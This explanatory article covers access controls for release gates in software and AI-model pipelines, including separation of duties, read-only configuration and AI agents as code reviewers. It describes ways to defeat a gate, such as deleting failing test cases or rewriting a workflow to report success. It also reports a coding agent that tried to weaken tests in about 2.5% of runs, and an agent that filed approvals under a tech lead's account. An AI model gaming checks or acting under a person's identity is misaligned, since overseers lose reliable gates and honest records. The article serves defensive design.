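# Access controls for evaluation and release-gate configuration in automated software pipelines

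## What a release gate is and which settings decide its result

An automated software pipeline is a sequence of programs that builds, tests and releases changes to software or an AI model. Engineers often call it CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. A release gate is a step in the pipeline that blocks a change unless it meets stated conditions, such as every test succeeding or a model answering enough test questions correctly. According to Microsoft's *Use release gates to protect quality*, quality departments used to do this job by hand with documents and guidelines.

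A gate consists of files and settings, so a developer can get a change through it by improving the change, or somebody can get it through by altering the gate. Access controls restrict who can alter the gate. The main ones are separation of duties, which divides a task so that no single party can complete it alone; read-only configuration, which the party being judged can see but cannot change; and audit logs, which record who changed what and when. Judging any of these controls requires knowing what it has to protect, which includes much more than the passing mark.

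### From proposal to release

Developers keep a project's files and their history in a repository. A branch is one line of development within it, and most projects release from a main branch. To change the software, a developer copies the main branch, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits back. Colleagues read the proposal and approve it or ask for changes. Meanwhile, a server builds the edited version and runs tests on it.

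Pipelines usually have a gate at the merge. On GitHub, a platform that hosts repositories, an administrator can make the main branch a protected branch, which accepts only changes that satisfy set rules. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists rules such as a minimum number of approving reviews and required checks, which are test runs that must succeed before the merge.

After the merge, the pipeline moves the software through stages, with more gates between them. The stages are typically a test environment, a staging environment that imitates the live one, and then production. CloudBees' *Define stage gate rules* describes entry rules, which determine whether a stage may begin, and exit rules, which determine whether the pipeline may move on. A rule can be an automated procedure or a named person's approval. Adobe's *Code Quality testing* describes three gates, for code quality, security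 and performance, with different consequences for different failures. A code security rating below B ends the run. Test coverage (roughly, the share of the code that the tests exercise) below 50% only pauses it, and a deployment manager, project manager or business owner can then override the failure.

An AI model goes through much the same process, with evaluations as the tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a grader (also called a scorer) as the logic that scores the result. Anthropic treats automated evaluations, run on each agent change and model upgrade, as the first line of defence against quality problems.

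### A definition and an example

Let x be the candidate, the version of the software or model that is up for release. The gate takes k measurements of it, m_1(x) to m_k(x), and compares each with a threshold t_i, the value that the measurement must reach. Then:

x passes if and only if the gate runs in full and m_i(x) ≥ t_i for every i from 1 to k.

When a lower number is better, as with the share of duplicated code, both sides of the comparison are negated and the same rule applies. A shortfall on any one measurement blocks the candidate, however good the others are. Commercial tools follow this pattern closely. For example, SonarSource's *Understanding quality gates* describes a gate as a set of conditions, each with a metric, a comparison operator and an error value. The gate fails if any condition fails.

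The definition of a release gate does not specify thresholds. SonarSource's default gate requires 80% test coverage of new code, while Adobe's requires 50% coverage. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), which concerns an application built on a language model, sets thresholds of 80% for task success, 90% for keeping track of context and 95% for safety. Those figures came from trial use before the study and from a trade-off between quality and speed of release. Thresholds are therefore judgements, and people can have good reasons to revise them.

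Consider an invented example, the 500-case gate. A company requires a new model to pass at least 95% of 500 evaluation cases. The model passes 470, which is 94%, and the gate blocks it. Any of the following would turn the result into a pass:

- developers improve the model until it passes 475 cases;
- somebody lowers the threshold to 93%;
- somebody deletes ten of the failing cases, which leaves 470 of 490, or 95.9%;
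- somebody skips the check.

Only the improvement changes the model. With the other three, users get the model that the gate blocked. The edits can also be small. Six deletions would be enough, since 470 of 494 is 95.1%.

The model can also pass the gate by chance. Model outputs vary from run to run, and if this model has an independent 94% chance of passing each case, it will reach 475 passes in about one run in five. Running the gate three times and keeping the best result gives it nearly an even chance of passing. Ordinary software has the same problem with flaky tests, which can pass or fail on identical code. According to *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024), the usual practice is to re-run a failing test and treat it as flaky if it then passes.

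It is easy to leave out of the code the condition that the gate runs in full. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) documents a production gate that reported a pass although one of its parts had run neither of its two checks and another had run six of eight. A database was not ready, so the affected checks produced no result. The gate counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none, and kept passing for about two weeks. The same fault would occur in the 500-case gate if the server crashed on the 30 cases that the model would have failed. The scorer would divide 470 passes by the 470 cases that finished, and the model would score 100%. Jeon's repair compared the number of checks run with the number defined and added a third verdict, "unable to determine", that counts as a failure, and the next run failed.

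Designers disagree about how a gate should treat missing evidence. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the gate three possible outputs (deploy, block, manual) and sends an inconclusive result to a person. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a case without any results is "not evaluable", which is neither a pass nor a failure. Adobe's performance test fails if a measurement is missing. GitHub is more lenient in one case. According to its *Troubleshooting required status checks*, if a filter skips a whole workflow, its checks stay pending and block the merge, but if a condition skips a single job, that job reports "Success". Anyone who can write the condition can therefore bypass the check without changing a threshold.

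### The layers of gate configuration

Gate configuration is everything that decides a gate's result apart from the software under test. *AgentAssay* defines it more narrowly, as seven settings that include statistical error bounds and a minimum coverage. Those settings are enough to compute a verdict from test results, but the definition is too narrow for access control because most of the layers described below can change the verdict without any change to those settings.

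| Layer | In the 500-case gate | An edit that lets the model through |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases and data | The 500 questions and their expected answers | Delete ten failing cases |
| Scoring code | The program that marks each answer right or wrong | Accept answers that are nearly right |
| Threshold | 95% | Lower it to 93% |
| Pipeline definition | The file that tells the server which steps to run, and when | Add a condition that skips the evaluation |
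| List of required checks | The rule that the evaluation must succeed before a merge | Take the evaluation off the list |
| Permission to edit that list | The accounts with administrator rights | Give the permission to somebody who wants the model out |

The settings in the bottom rows override those in the top rows. If someone removes an evaluation from the list of required checks, its threshold can no longer block a release, however well the threshold itself is protected. The security of the list depends in turn on how well the permission to edit it is controlled.

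The pipeline definition deserves more suspicion than it tends to get, because it often sits in the same repository as the code and one pull request can change both. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that 43.1% to 56.2% of such combined changes by coding agents (AI models that edit and run code) merged without human inspection. The list of required checks also leaves gaps, since a rule protects only the branches it names. At the fintech startup in *Who Approved This?* (2026), six pull requests merged before their tests had started, which broke no rule because the control did not cover their target branches. By default, SonarSource's product ignores the coverage condition until a change has at least 20 new lines to cover, though an administrator can turn that allowance off.

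The six layers omit the machine on which the tests run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, while varying only the computing resources. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous setup than under the strictest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes, and the score changed no more than noise would explain. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks it could not solve before. The model in the 500-case gate needs one point, so if its cases are tasks of this kind, the memory limit belongs in the gate configuration along with the threshold.

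### Who can do what

Power over these layers comes down to six rights:

- Read: see the tests, thresholds and rules.
- Propose: submit a change for others to consider.
- Approve: accept a change that somebody has proposed.
- Write: put a change into effect.
- Run: start the gate and report its result.
- Bypass: release a change that has not passed, with authority to do so.

Platforms bundle these rights differently. Microsoft's *Set Git repository permissions* describes the defaults on Azure DevOps. Readers can see a repository and open and comment on pull requests, and contributors can also write to it. Only project administrators can edit the policies that protect a branch, and no group can bypass those policies unless someone grants it that right. On GitHub, people with administrator permissions are exempt from a protected branch's rules unless someone turns the exemption off. An organisation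 that moves from one platform to the other and keeps the same job titles therefore changes who can bypass its gates.

SLSA's *Source*, part of a specification for secure software production, mainly restricts who can approve changes. An untrusted person may be able to read, propose and even review a change, but may not approve one. At the specification's highest level, two trusted people must agree to every change in a protected branch.

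Someone who has only the right to run the evaluation may still get a borderline model through by running it repeatedly. On GitHub, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check in it, unless the rule names a particular app as the only accepted source. If the rule doesn't name one, a developer with ordinary write access could mark the 500-case evaluation as successful without running it.

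### Why people weaken gates

Somebody who makes a gate easier to pass may be correcting a bad test, saving time before a deadline, or hiding something.

Legitimate corrections to an evaluation can change its score substantially. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce some tasks exactly. After repairs, the model scored 95%. The team also loosened the scaffold, the software through which the model acts, so the grading errors do not account for the whole difference, but the original test did need correcting.

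Convenience is harder to identify, because there is often a reasonable argument for it. In *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows*, Sousa and Correia (2026) recommend a separate fast lane that lets urgent fixes skip the full pipeline, arguing that a serious fault does more damage the longer the fix takes. They advise using it very sparingly. Standards can also slip less noticeably. In interviews for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), developers said their colleagues more readily accepted another flaky (unreliable) test when the system was already flaky.

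The xz case is the clearest example of deception. Over more than two years, an attacker using the name Jia Tan became a maintainer of xz, a compression library widely used on Linux, and then planted a backdoor in it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists several changes the attacker made to tests and checks. In July 2023, Jia Tan disabled one feature in the builds that Google's oss-fuzz service tests automatically, citing a technical incompatibility. According to the timeline, this change "may well be innocuous on its own", although it also helped set up the attack. In February 2024, Jia Tan put a small typo into a program that checks whether a security feature called Landlock is available. The typo stopped the program from compiling, so the check always reported Landlock as unavailable. The backdoor itself was hidden in files that looked like ordinary test data.

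People sometimes weaken gates without meaning to. Microsoft's *Optimizing Git policy management at scale* (2026) describes rules that engineers misconfigure by accident, or that drift from their intended state when people manage them by hand. Jeon's gate, too, passed on missing checks without anyone intending it.

Good and bad reasons for changing a gate can produce the same edit. Suppose a colleague deletes ten failing cases from the 500-case gate. The expected answers may have been wrong, the release may be due on Friday, or the cases may expose a defect the colleague wants to hide. The change record shows the same ten deletions whatever the reason. Adobe's guidance on false alarms contains a real example. Its scanner can mistake harmless code containing the word "password" for a stored password, and a developer may then add a line that suppresses the warning. The same line could hide a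 real password, which should be removed instead. A reviewer can tell the difference by looking at the code, but that may not work with flaky tests. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) found that the test's source and the log are not enough to diagnose most flaky failures in end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole system at once.

An edit can be unsound even when the motive is honest. Suppose that 100 of the 500 cases are ambiguous and that the model passes 94 of them. Dropping all 100 leaves 376 of 400, still 94%, and the gate still blocks the model. But people look for faults in the tests that fail. A conscientious engineer who reads only the 30 failures will find six ambiguous cases and delete them for a good reason, and the model will pass with 470 of 494. A reviewer who checks each of the six deletions will agree with all of them. To catch the problem, the reviewer would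 have to ask how the engineer chose those six and whether anyone had looked at the 94 ambiguous cases that the model passed.

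## Separation of duties: who may change a gate and who may approve the change

The engineer who deleted six ambiguous cases from the 500-case gate wanted the model to pass and could also decide what counted as passing. Separation of duties would give that decision to someone else. Accountants have long worked this way, and the paper that brought the idea into computer security proposed a stricter rule than most software teams follow.

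### From bookkeeping to gates

Military computer security was mostly about secrecy. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses need integrity more, meaning records that nobody can falsify or corrupt. They relied on two mechanisms, backed by a log.

Protected data can be changed only through a well-formed transaction, a fixed procedure that always leaves the data consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk can change a balance only by entering a payment against both accounts, and the system records both entries or neither. A second mechanism, separation of duty, divides a task among different people. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) gives the example of a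 purchasing department in which different people request the goods, issue the order, receive the delivery and authorise the payment.

A well-formed transaction can still be fraudulent. A program that pays invoices could keep the books balanced while paying a company its programmer owns. Clark and Wilson's most basic separation rule therefore bars anyone who may create a transaction, or certify that it is correct, from executing it on real data. A programmer who wanted to steal through the payment program would need somebody else to run it.

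In Katzke and Ruthberg's summary, the model has nine rules, four for the computer to enforce and five that need certification. The computer can check who a user is and whether that user may run a given program on given data. A person still has to judge whether the program is right and whether the division of duties makes sense, which is generally much harder. Similarly, GitHub can stop a developer from approving her own pull request, but a person has to judge whether 95% is the right threshold for a gate and whether the reviewer is as eager to release as the developer.

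The rule can be applied to a gate by treating each evaluation of a candidate as a transaction. The pipeline runs the evaluation, compares the result with the threshold, and accepts or rejects the whole candidate. People create and certify this transaction when they choose the test cases, write the scorer and set the threshold. They execute it when they submit a candidate. So whoever sets the threshold should not also submit candidates to the gate.

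Separation of duties suits the evaluation of AI models better than ordinary software. Developers normally write tests for their own code, often in the same pull request, and they tend to know best what the code should do. A strict reading of Clark and Wilson would forbid that. One compromise is to let developers add tests but not delete or loosen them. This works if the gate requires every test to succeed, because an extra test can't make such a gate easier to pass. It doesn't work if the gate requires a percentage, because easy tests can raise the pass rate. The blocked model in the 500-case gate passes 470 cases, or 94%. If a developer adds 100 easy cases and the model passes them all, it reaches 570 of 600, exactly the required 95%.

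### Fixed roles or a different person each time

Clark and Wilson suggested static separation, in which each user has a fixed set of programs to run. Nash and Poland thought this was too rigid for real offices (*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, 1990).

Nash and Poland use the example of processing an invoice. Under static separation, clerks enter invoices into the system, purchasing officers verify that the goods arrived at the agreed price, supervisors authorise payment, and nobody does anyone else's job. In practice, a purchasing officer with time to spare will help the clerks clear a backlog, and a supervisor will verify an especially complicated invoice. But according to Nash and Poland, an officer never verifies an invoice that the same officer entered.

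Dynamic separation of duties lets a person carry out different steps on different items, but not on the same item. In Nash and Poland's version, a person may carry out a step on an item, such as an invoice, if their job covers that step and they have carried out no other step on that item. To enforce this, the computer keeps a label on each invoice with a space for every step and fills in the name of whoever completes it. If someone later alters the invoice, the computer can clear the names from any steps the change invalidates, and people must repeat those steps.

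The label has to record individuals. Nash and Poland criticise an earlier design that checked only roles. If any purchasing officer may enter invoices and verify them, checking only the role lets one officer do both to the same invoice. A permission such as "maintainers may approve changes" has the same weakness unless the platform also compares the approver's name with the author's.

Pull-request review is a form of dynamic separation. Any colleague with the right permission may approve a change, but its author may not. This rule does not stop people from changing a gate that their own work must pass. Suppose that on Monday Ana proposes lowering the 500-case threshold to 93%, and Ben approves. On Tuesday Ana submits her model, which scores 94%, and Ben approves that too. Nobody has broken the rule, because Ben approved both changes and wrote neither. But Ana has set the threshold for her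 own work, which is what Clark and Wilson wanted to prevent. Checking each change separately will miss this conflict.

Nash and Poland also discuss security researcher Robert Jueneman's point that an employee may need to stay away from a record because it is about that employee. They thought a standardised product would have great trouble predicting such indirect links. Similarly, a threshold file doesn't list the people whose releases depend on it.

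An organisation can stop people from changing the thresholds their own models must meet by giving ownership of the thresholds to an evaluation team that submits no models. That team's role is static, while everyone else reviews each other's work and can switch between author and reviewer from one change to the next. Corrections to a threshold then have to wait for the evaluation team.

Strict rules also invite evasion. At lunchtime, the only person in the office who can authorise payments may already have verified the invoice, and so be barred from authorising its payment. Nash and Poland warn that if the rules make everyone wait, staff will break them, for example by "borrowing" passwords. The log will then show two names for one person's work. They propose letting a colleague redo the verification and take responsibility for it, which frees the original verifier to authorise the payment.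 On a software team, a colleague could take over as the author of a threshold change, and the original author could then approve it. Two people would still have examined the change, provided the colleague did more than copy it.

### When a second person helps

The case for separation of duties rests on four premises:

1. The author gains if the change goes through.
2. The second person does not share that gain.
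3. The two do not collude.
4. The second person examines the change properly.

If all of these assumptions hold, an author who wants to weaken a gate needs approval from a reviewer who has no reason to ignore the problem. The assumption that authors gain from weakening a gate is plausible, since developers generally want their work to ship. Even when an author has nothing at stake, a reviewer can still catch honest mistakes. But the assumptions about the reviewer fail in ordinary workplaces.

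In a company of two founders, both gain from every release, so the reviewer shares the author's interest. They can collude without planning to, because each will want the other's approval next week and a refusal today could make it harder to get. Two people may also be too few, because under Nash and Poland's rule a job with three steps, such as proposing, approving and releasing, needs three people.

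Banks faced a similar problem with the RGL250, a hand-held device that produced authentication codes for payment instructions. Nash and Poland report that several thousand were in use. The device issued a code only after two officers had approved the instruction, one from a Green team and one from a Yellow team. Managers chose each day which officers were active, to make collusion harder. For small branches, though, the manufacturer suggested that a manager could also act as an authorising officer by holding a second identity on the device. Nash and Poland infer that some banks accepted this because nobody could hide misuse of the two identities in so small an office. A company whose only staff are its two founders is in much the same position. Requiring a second approval won't prevent much, but it is hard for one founder to lower a threshold without the other noticing.

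Separation of duties assumes that the reviewer examines each change carefully, which a hurried reviewer may not do. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of bad changes when reading carefully, but when busy reads only one change in four and approves the rest unread. The busy reviewer lets through 80% of bad changes, because 75% go unread and a fifth of the remaining 25% are missed. The platform records the same approval whether or not the reviewer read the change. Gate changes are especially easy to approve unread because they are so small. A reviewer who would hesitate over 400 lines of new code may not hesitate over a threshold that changes from 95 to 93.

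Sometimes no second person approves a change, even though the log shows an approval. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises an audit by Adam Manji, the technical lead at the fintech startup Bashi AI. Of 263 gated merges, 71 rested only on approvals that a coding agent had filed through Manji's own account. GitHub logged each of these as Manji's approval, and Manji had kept no record of which approvals were personal decisions and which the agent had made. The log was as misleading as if someone had borrowed Manji's password.

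A manager who sets both the deadline and the threshold is a harder case, because nobody breaks a rule. Suppose an engineer, at the manager's request, proposes lowering the threshold from 95% to 93%, and the manager approves. Neither approved their own change, and the manager may have reviewed it carefully, but both want the release out by Friday and the engineer is in no position to refuse. Having another engineer on the team approve the change wouldn't help much if the same manager writes that engineer's appraisal. Adobe's rules let a project manager or business owner override a failed coverage check, and those people may well be responsible for the deadline. The problem needs an organisational remedy, not a platform setting. The approver should be someone who loses nothing if the release slips, and whose boss loses nothing either.

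### What the standards require

SLSA is the most exact of the standards in this area about who must agree to a change. At Source Level 4, version 1.2 of the specification requires agreement from two trusted people, one of whom can be the author. If the author is not a trusted person, two trusted people must review the change.

The approval must cover the final revision. Otherwise, a developer could get a harmless change approved and then lower the gate's threshold just before the merge. An approval also applies only to its own context, such as one branch of one repository. The platform must clearly show reviewers what the change will do.

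SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation authorises to propose and approve changes, so an AI model can't be one of the two people in a two-person review. A separate category, the trusted robot, covers automation that the organisation authorises to act in explicitly defined contexts. A single person must not be able to influence the robot's identity or code. An organisation may grant a trusted robot a permanent exception, such as letting it merge changes without two-person review. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies. These bots do narrow jobs with fairly predictable results. A general-purpose coding agent seems unlikely to qualify, because it does whatever it is prompted to do and a single developer can write the prompt.

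Level 4 covers a gate threshold stored as a file in a protected branch. The list of required checks is usually a platform setting, which an administrator can edit without changing a branch. Under SLSA's continuity rule, an organisation whose control lapses must restart its claim of continuous enforcement from a later revision, but the rule doesn't require a second person to approve the administrator's edit. The specification also has no requirement about what the two trusted persons stand to gain, and its only guidance on thoroughness is that reviews should cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, so the manager and the engineer with the Friday deadline could easily meet Level 4.

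NIST, the US standards institute, is less specific. In control AC-5 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, it asks an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separation and to define access rights that support that separation. The organisation chooses the duties, so it could comply without considering its release gates. The accompanying guidance gives one relevant example, which is that the people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions.

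Under version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, a company that manually reviews its own software before release must use a reviewer who knows secure coding practices and did not write the code, and must also get management's approval for the change. The standard also separates roles between test and production systems, but a company with few staff may give one person several roles if extra procedures, such as separate accounts, keep that person accountable. Requiring management approval makes a senior person responsible for the release, but that person may also have promised the release date and so have a reason to approve the change.

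### When an AI agent writes the change

A developer on GitHub can ask Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to write a change and open the pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that developer's approval does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve the change. If only Copilot counted as the author, the developer could approve the change they requested, and one person would satisfy a rule meant for two. GitHub also attributes a scheduled automation's work to the person who created the automation, so that person can't approve it. The coding agent itself can't approve or merge a pull request.

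These rules work only if GitHub can detect that an agent did the work. They don't cover another company's agent that uses a person's login, which is how the agent at Bashi AI could approve changes as Manji.

The RGL250 did not require the clerks who typed in payment instructions to identify themselves, because the banks held the authorising officers responsible for checking the clerks' work. Agents could be treated the same way, so that it matters little who or what wrote a change as long as two accountable people approve it. SLSA's option of two trusted reviewers has the same effect. GitHub's rule is looser because, where a repository requires one approval, only one person other than the requester has to look at the change, and the requester may never have read it.

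Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to make Copilot an approver. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes the feature, which is in public preview and off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval counts towards the required number. New commits cancel the approval, as they would a human's, and administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. (Path rules can also demand approval from a particular human team, as in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026).)

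Copilot may also review its own work. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's coding agent. GitHub's guidance from June required a human to review and merge anything that agent wrote. The announcement of Copilot approvals neither repeats nor withdraws that requirement, so a team that turns them on would be wise to test what happens when Copilot reviews its coding agent's pull requests.

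Anthropic launched a similar product in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a suite of agents that can review a pull request, fix its problems and approve it where a team's policy allows. The policy is a file in the repository that sets how many people each kind of change needs. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists several ways a change can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. The author can count toward the required number, so the author alone may satisfy a policy that requires one person. If the policy requires nobody, a bot's change can merge without any human having seen it. Claude can also approve an unreviewed change unless the policy makes its approval conditional on a review.

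An approval policy is itself gate configuration, so it matters where the approver gets its instructions. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the policy that applies to it. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer reads its custom instructions from the branch under review so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. The author of a change can therefore rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. This is convenient while the review is only advice, but once the review counts as an approval, it gives the author some influence over the approver, which SLSA's condition for a trusted robot was meant to exclude.

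In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) objects that Anthropic's permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer a team's agents unguarded. Mawer would use classifiers, models that estimate how risky a change is, to add reviewers but never to remove them. At worst, a mistaken classifier could then leave a change with the reviewers it would have had anyway.

Anthropic's Claude Code team has removed human approval for some changes. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team looks for the minimum human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or reverts (merged changes that the team has to undo). According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of Wang's post, a classifier sorts changes by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one and high-risk changes need two. A second classifier can require human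 review where the first did not. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

Those figures are good evidence that fewer human approvals don't necessarily lead to more broken code, at least on a team with many layers of automated checking. They are weak evidence about changes to gates, because teams revert a change when something visibly breaks. Lowering a threshold from 95% to 93% breaks nothing, and it makes later problems less likely to show up.

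### Is a model a second party to its own output?

The value of a second reviewer depends on how far the two reviewers' mistakes overlap. Suppose that each misses 20% of bad changes. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they make identical errors, together they miss 20%, and the second review has achieved nothing. More generally:

joint miss rate = m × q

Here m is the share of bad changes that the first reviewer misses, and q is the share of those misses that the second reviewer also misses. When m is 0.2, q is 0.2 if the reviewers' errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If q is 0.6, the pair misses 12% of bad changes.

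Human reviewers are not fully independent either. Suppose that half the time, the second reviewer sees a colleague's approval and approves the change without reading it. Then q is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the pair misses 12%. So two models that miss some of the same problems could do as well as two people when one sometimes relies on the other's approval.

Two copies of the same model share their training, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that separate runs of one model can still find different bugs. GitHub also compared one model with two, using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. At $3 per review, the best single-model set-up caught 61.3% of critical bugs and the two models together caught 66.2%, so mixing models cut the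 misses from 38.7% to 33.8%. Two independent reviewers who each missed 38.7% would jointly miss only 15%. These figures can't be used to calculate q, however, because the two models shared the budget that the single model had to itself.

A developer's log supports the same conclusion. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) counted 51 occasions on which a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and the second model found a serious bug on 29 of them. Another run of Claude might have found some of those bugs too, and one person's log is a small, informal sample, but 29 out of 51 is still a high rate for code that had already passed a review.

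The formula also treats the bad changes as fixed, but an author can keep revising a rejected change to get it past the reviewer. If each new version of a bad change has an independent 20% chance of getting past, an author who submits five versions will succeed about 67% of the time, and one who submits ten about 89%. A human reviewer would probably start asking questions by the fourth attempt, but an automated reviewer with no record of earlier attempts can't notice the pattern, and a coding agent can easily produce ten versions.

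A model's record as a second party is mixed on the four premises. It has no bonus or deadline, but its training may have given the author and the reviewer the same idea of what a good change looks like. People who collude need at least an understanding, which one of them may later reveal, whereas two copies of a model can pass the same bad change without any contact because whatever makes it look right to one makes it look right to the other. A model may well be more attentive than a person. The single-model set-up in GitHub's test missed 39% of critical bugs, while the hypothetical reviewer with the busy Friday let through 80% of bad changes.

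A model's review is therefore useful for finding bugs, even in its own code. But a change that lowers a threshold from 95% to 93% may contain no bug, and whether to approve it depends on what the organisation is willing to release and who will answer for it. GitHub's benchmark doesn't test that kind of judgement. For gate configuration, SLSA's requirement for human reviewers looks right for now. A model's review can be an additional required check, with two people still approving the change. Teams that let Copilot approve pull requests can mostly achieve this by leaving the tests, scoring code, thresholds and pipeline files off the list of paths it may approve.

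## Read-only configuration: where gate settings are kept and who can write to them

Requiring two people to approve a threshold change is pointless if a developer can make the change without approval. Read-only configuration should prevent this, but engineers use "read-only" for several arrangements, which differ in who can still change the settings.

### Four meanings of "read-only"

On the machine that runs the 500-case gate, an administrator could use file permissions to make the file that holds the 95% threshold read-only. This gives little protection if the evaluation runs under the account that owns the file, since the owner can restore write access with one command. On Unix-like systems, anyone who can write to the folder can usually delete and replace even a read-only file. The permission also applies only on that machine. Git, the program that keeps the history of most repositories,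 doesn't record whether a file is writable, so a developer can edit the threshold file in a fresh copy of the repository, change 95 to 93, and submit a pull request as usual.

Under a review rule on certain paths, any developer may edit the threshold file and propose the new version, but the platform won't merge it until named people approve. Those people, and anyone who can change the rule, can in effect write to the file. In the 500-case example, the change to 93% can't merge until the evaluation team approves it. The rule protects only the paths it lists. If it lists the threshold file but not the script that reads it, a developer can lower the threshold without the team's approval by making the script subtract two from the value it reads.

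An organisation can also keep settings outside the project's repository, either on the platform's administration pages or in another repository. Pull requests to the project then cannot change them, and only the platform's administrators or the other repository's maintainers have write access. Contributors can still change anything left in the project. For example, if a company moves its 95% pass threshold but leaves the 500 test cases in the project, a contributor can still raise the pass rate by deleting failing cases.

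In the last arrangement, the pipeline overwrites the tests with a trusted copy just before scoring. Developers can edit the tests freely, but only whoever maintains the trusted copy can make a lasting change. If someone deletes ten failing cases, the pipeline restores them and the model scores 94% again. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) protected the scoring of a small coding agent this way in *FrogNano*. They judged that the agent tried to cheat in about 2.5% of runs, mostly by weakening a test, and that none of those attempts earned a pass.

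A clean copy doesn't protect files that the pipeline fails to restore, such as the test program's settings or a library that the scorer loads. The candidate's code also runs during the test and could rewrite the results file if it has permission. Restoring the clean copy overwrites legitimate corrections too, so an engineer who fixes a wrong expected answer will see no effect until the copy's keeper adopts the fix.

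### When a change supplies its own test

The pipeline definition is the hardest part to protect, because a change can include edits to the instructions for testing it. GitHub calls a pipeline definition a workflow and stores it as a file in the repository. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the ordinary pull-request trigger runs the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, a trial merge of the change into its target branch. So when a pull request edits the workflow, GitHub tests that pull request with the edited version.

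Suppose the 500-case evaluation is a required check called "evaluation". A developer can replace the command that runs the cases with one that does nothing and reports success, and keep the check's name. The successful "evaluation" check then satisfies GitHub's requirement. Accepting results only from a trusted app doesn't help, because the result still comes from GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows. A reviewer might spot the edit, but the check looks the same as a real pass.

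The design is sensible because a change that introduces a new build tool often needs a matching change to the workflow, and developers want to try the two together before merging. Any remedy makes this less convenient.

One remedy is to take the workflow definition from the protected branch. GitHub's pull_request_target trigger does this. Since 8 December 2025, it has always used the workflow on the repository's default branch, usually main, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Before then, it used the workflow on whichever branch the pull request was aimed at, so an old branch could supply an outdated workflow with flaws the team had already fixed on main.

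A developer can't edit the protected definition and benefit from the edit in the same pull request. But the workflow still has to fetch the proposed code to test it, and if it runs the proposed copy of the scoring script, the developer can again control the result by editing that script. These workflows also have access to the repository's secrets, such as passwords, so GitHub advises using the trigger only when necessary and keeping untrusted code from influencing the run. This advice is hard for a gate to follow because it has to run code that nobody has accepted yet.

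The 500-case gate could get around this by splitting the work between two jobs. The first job runs the model without access to secrets and saves its 500 answers. The second job, defined on the protected branch, grades the saved answers without running anything from the pull request. This split is harder for ordinary software, because a test usually has to call the code to check it.

Another remedy is to keep the definition in a separate repository, so that write access to the project gives a developer no rights there. The tests, scorer and threshold can move there as well. This makes changes harder to coordinate. If a developer changes the format of the model's answers, someone has to update the scorer at about the same time, and that person may be on another team with other priorities.

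Organisation-level settings apply to many repositories at once, and a repository's own administrators can't edit them. In a March roadmap, GitHub (2026) argued that security across thousands of repositories needs central policy because individual workflow files are easy to get wrong. In June, GitHub (2026) released a preview of such a policy, which lets administrators decide who may trigger workflows and which events may start them. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, this closes the gap that lets an attacker modify a workflow file and run it.

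By default, everyone with write access can trigger workflows. Under the new rules, an organisation can withhold that right from some contributors. But the rules cover only who can trigger a workflow and on which events, not what the workflow contains. Most developers need to trigger pull-request workflows, and anyone who can trigger one can still run an altered version. The rules also can't require an evaluation to run 500 cases. For a release gate, the most useful organisation-level setting is therefore one that requires the pipeline to run a definition from a separate repository.

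### GitHub's controls, one at a time

Consider Ana again, whose model scores 94% against a threshold of 95%, and suppose that her company adopts GitHub's controls in turn.

The team starts with a required check as its only control. Ana can defeat the check by rewriting the workflow, but a fault elsewhere in the pipeline can also defeat it. GitHub counts a check as passed if its result is "success", "skipped" or "neutral", and it skips a job if another job that it depends on fails. So if the job that prepares the evaluation's data crashes, the evaluation may be skipped and not block the merge. The team can avoid this by setting the evaluation to run regardless of what happened before it.

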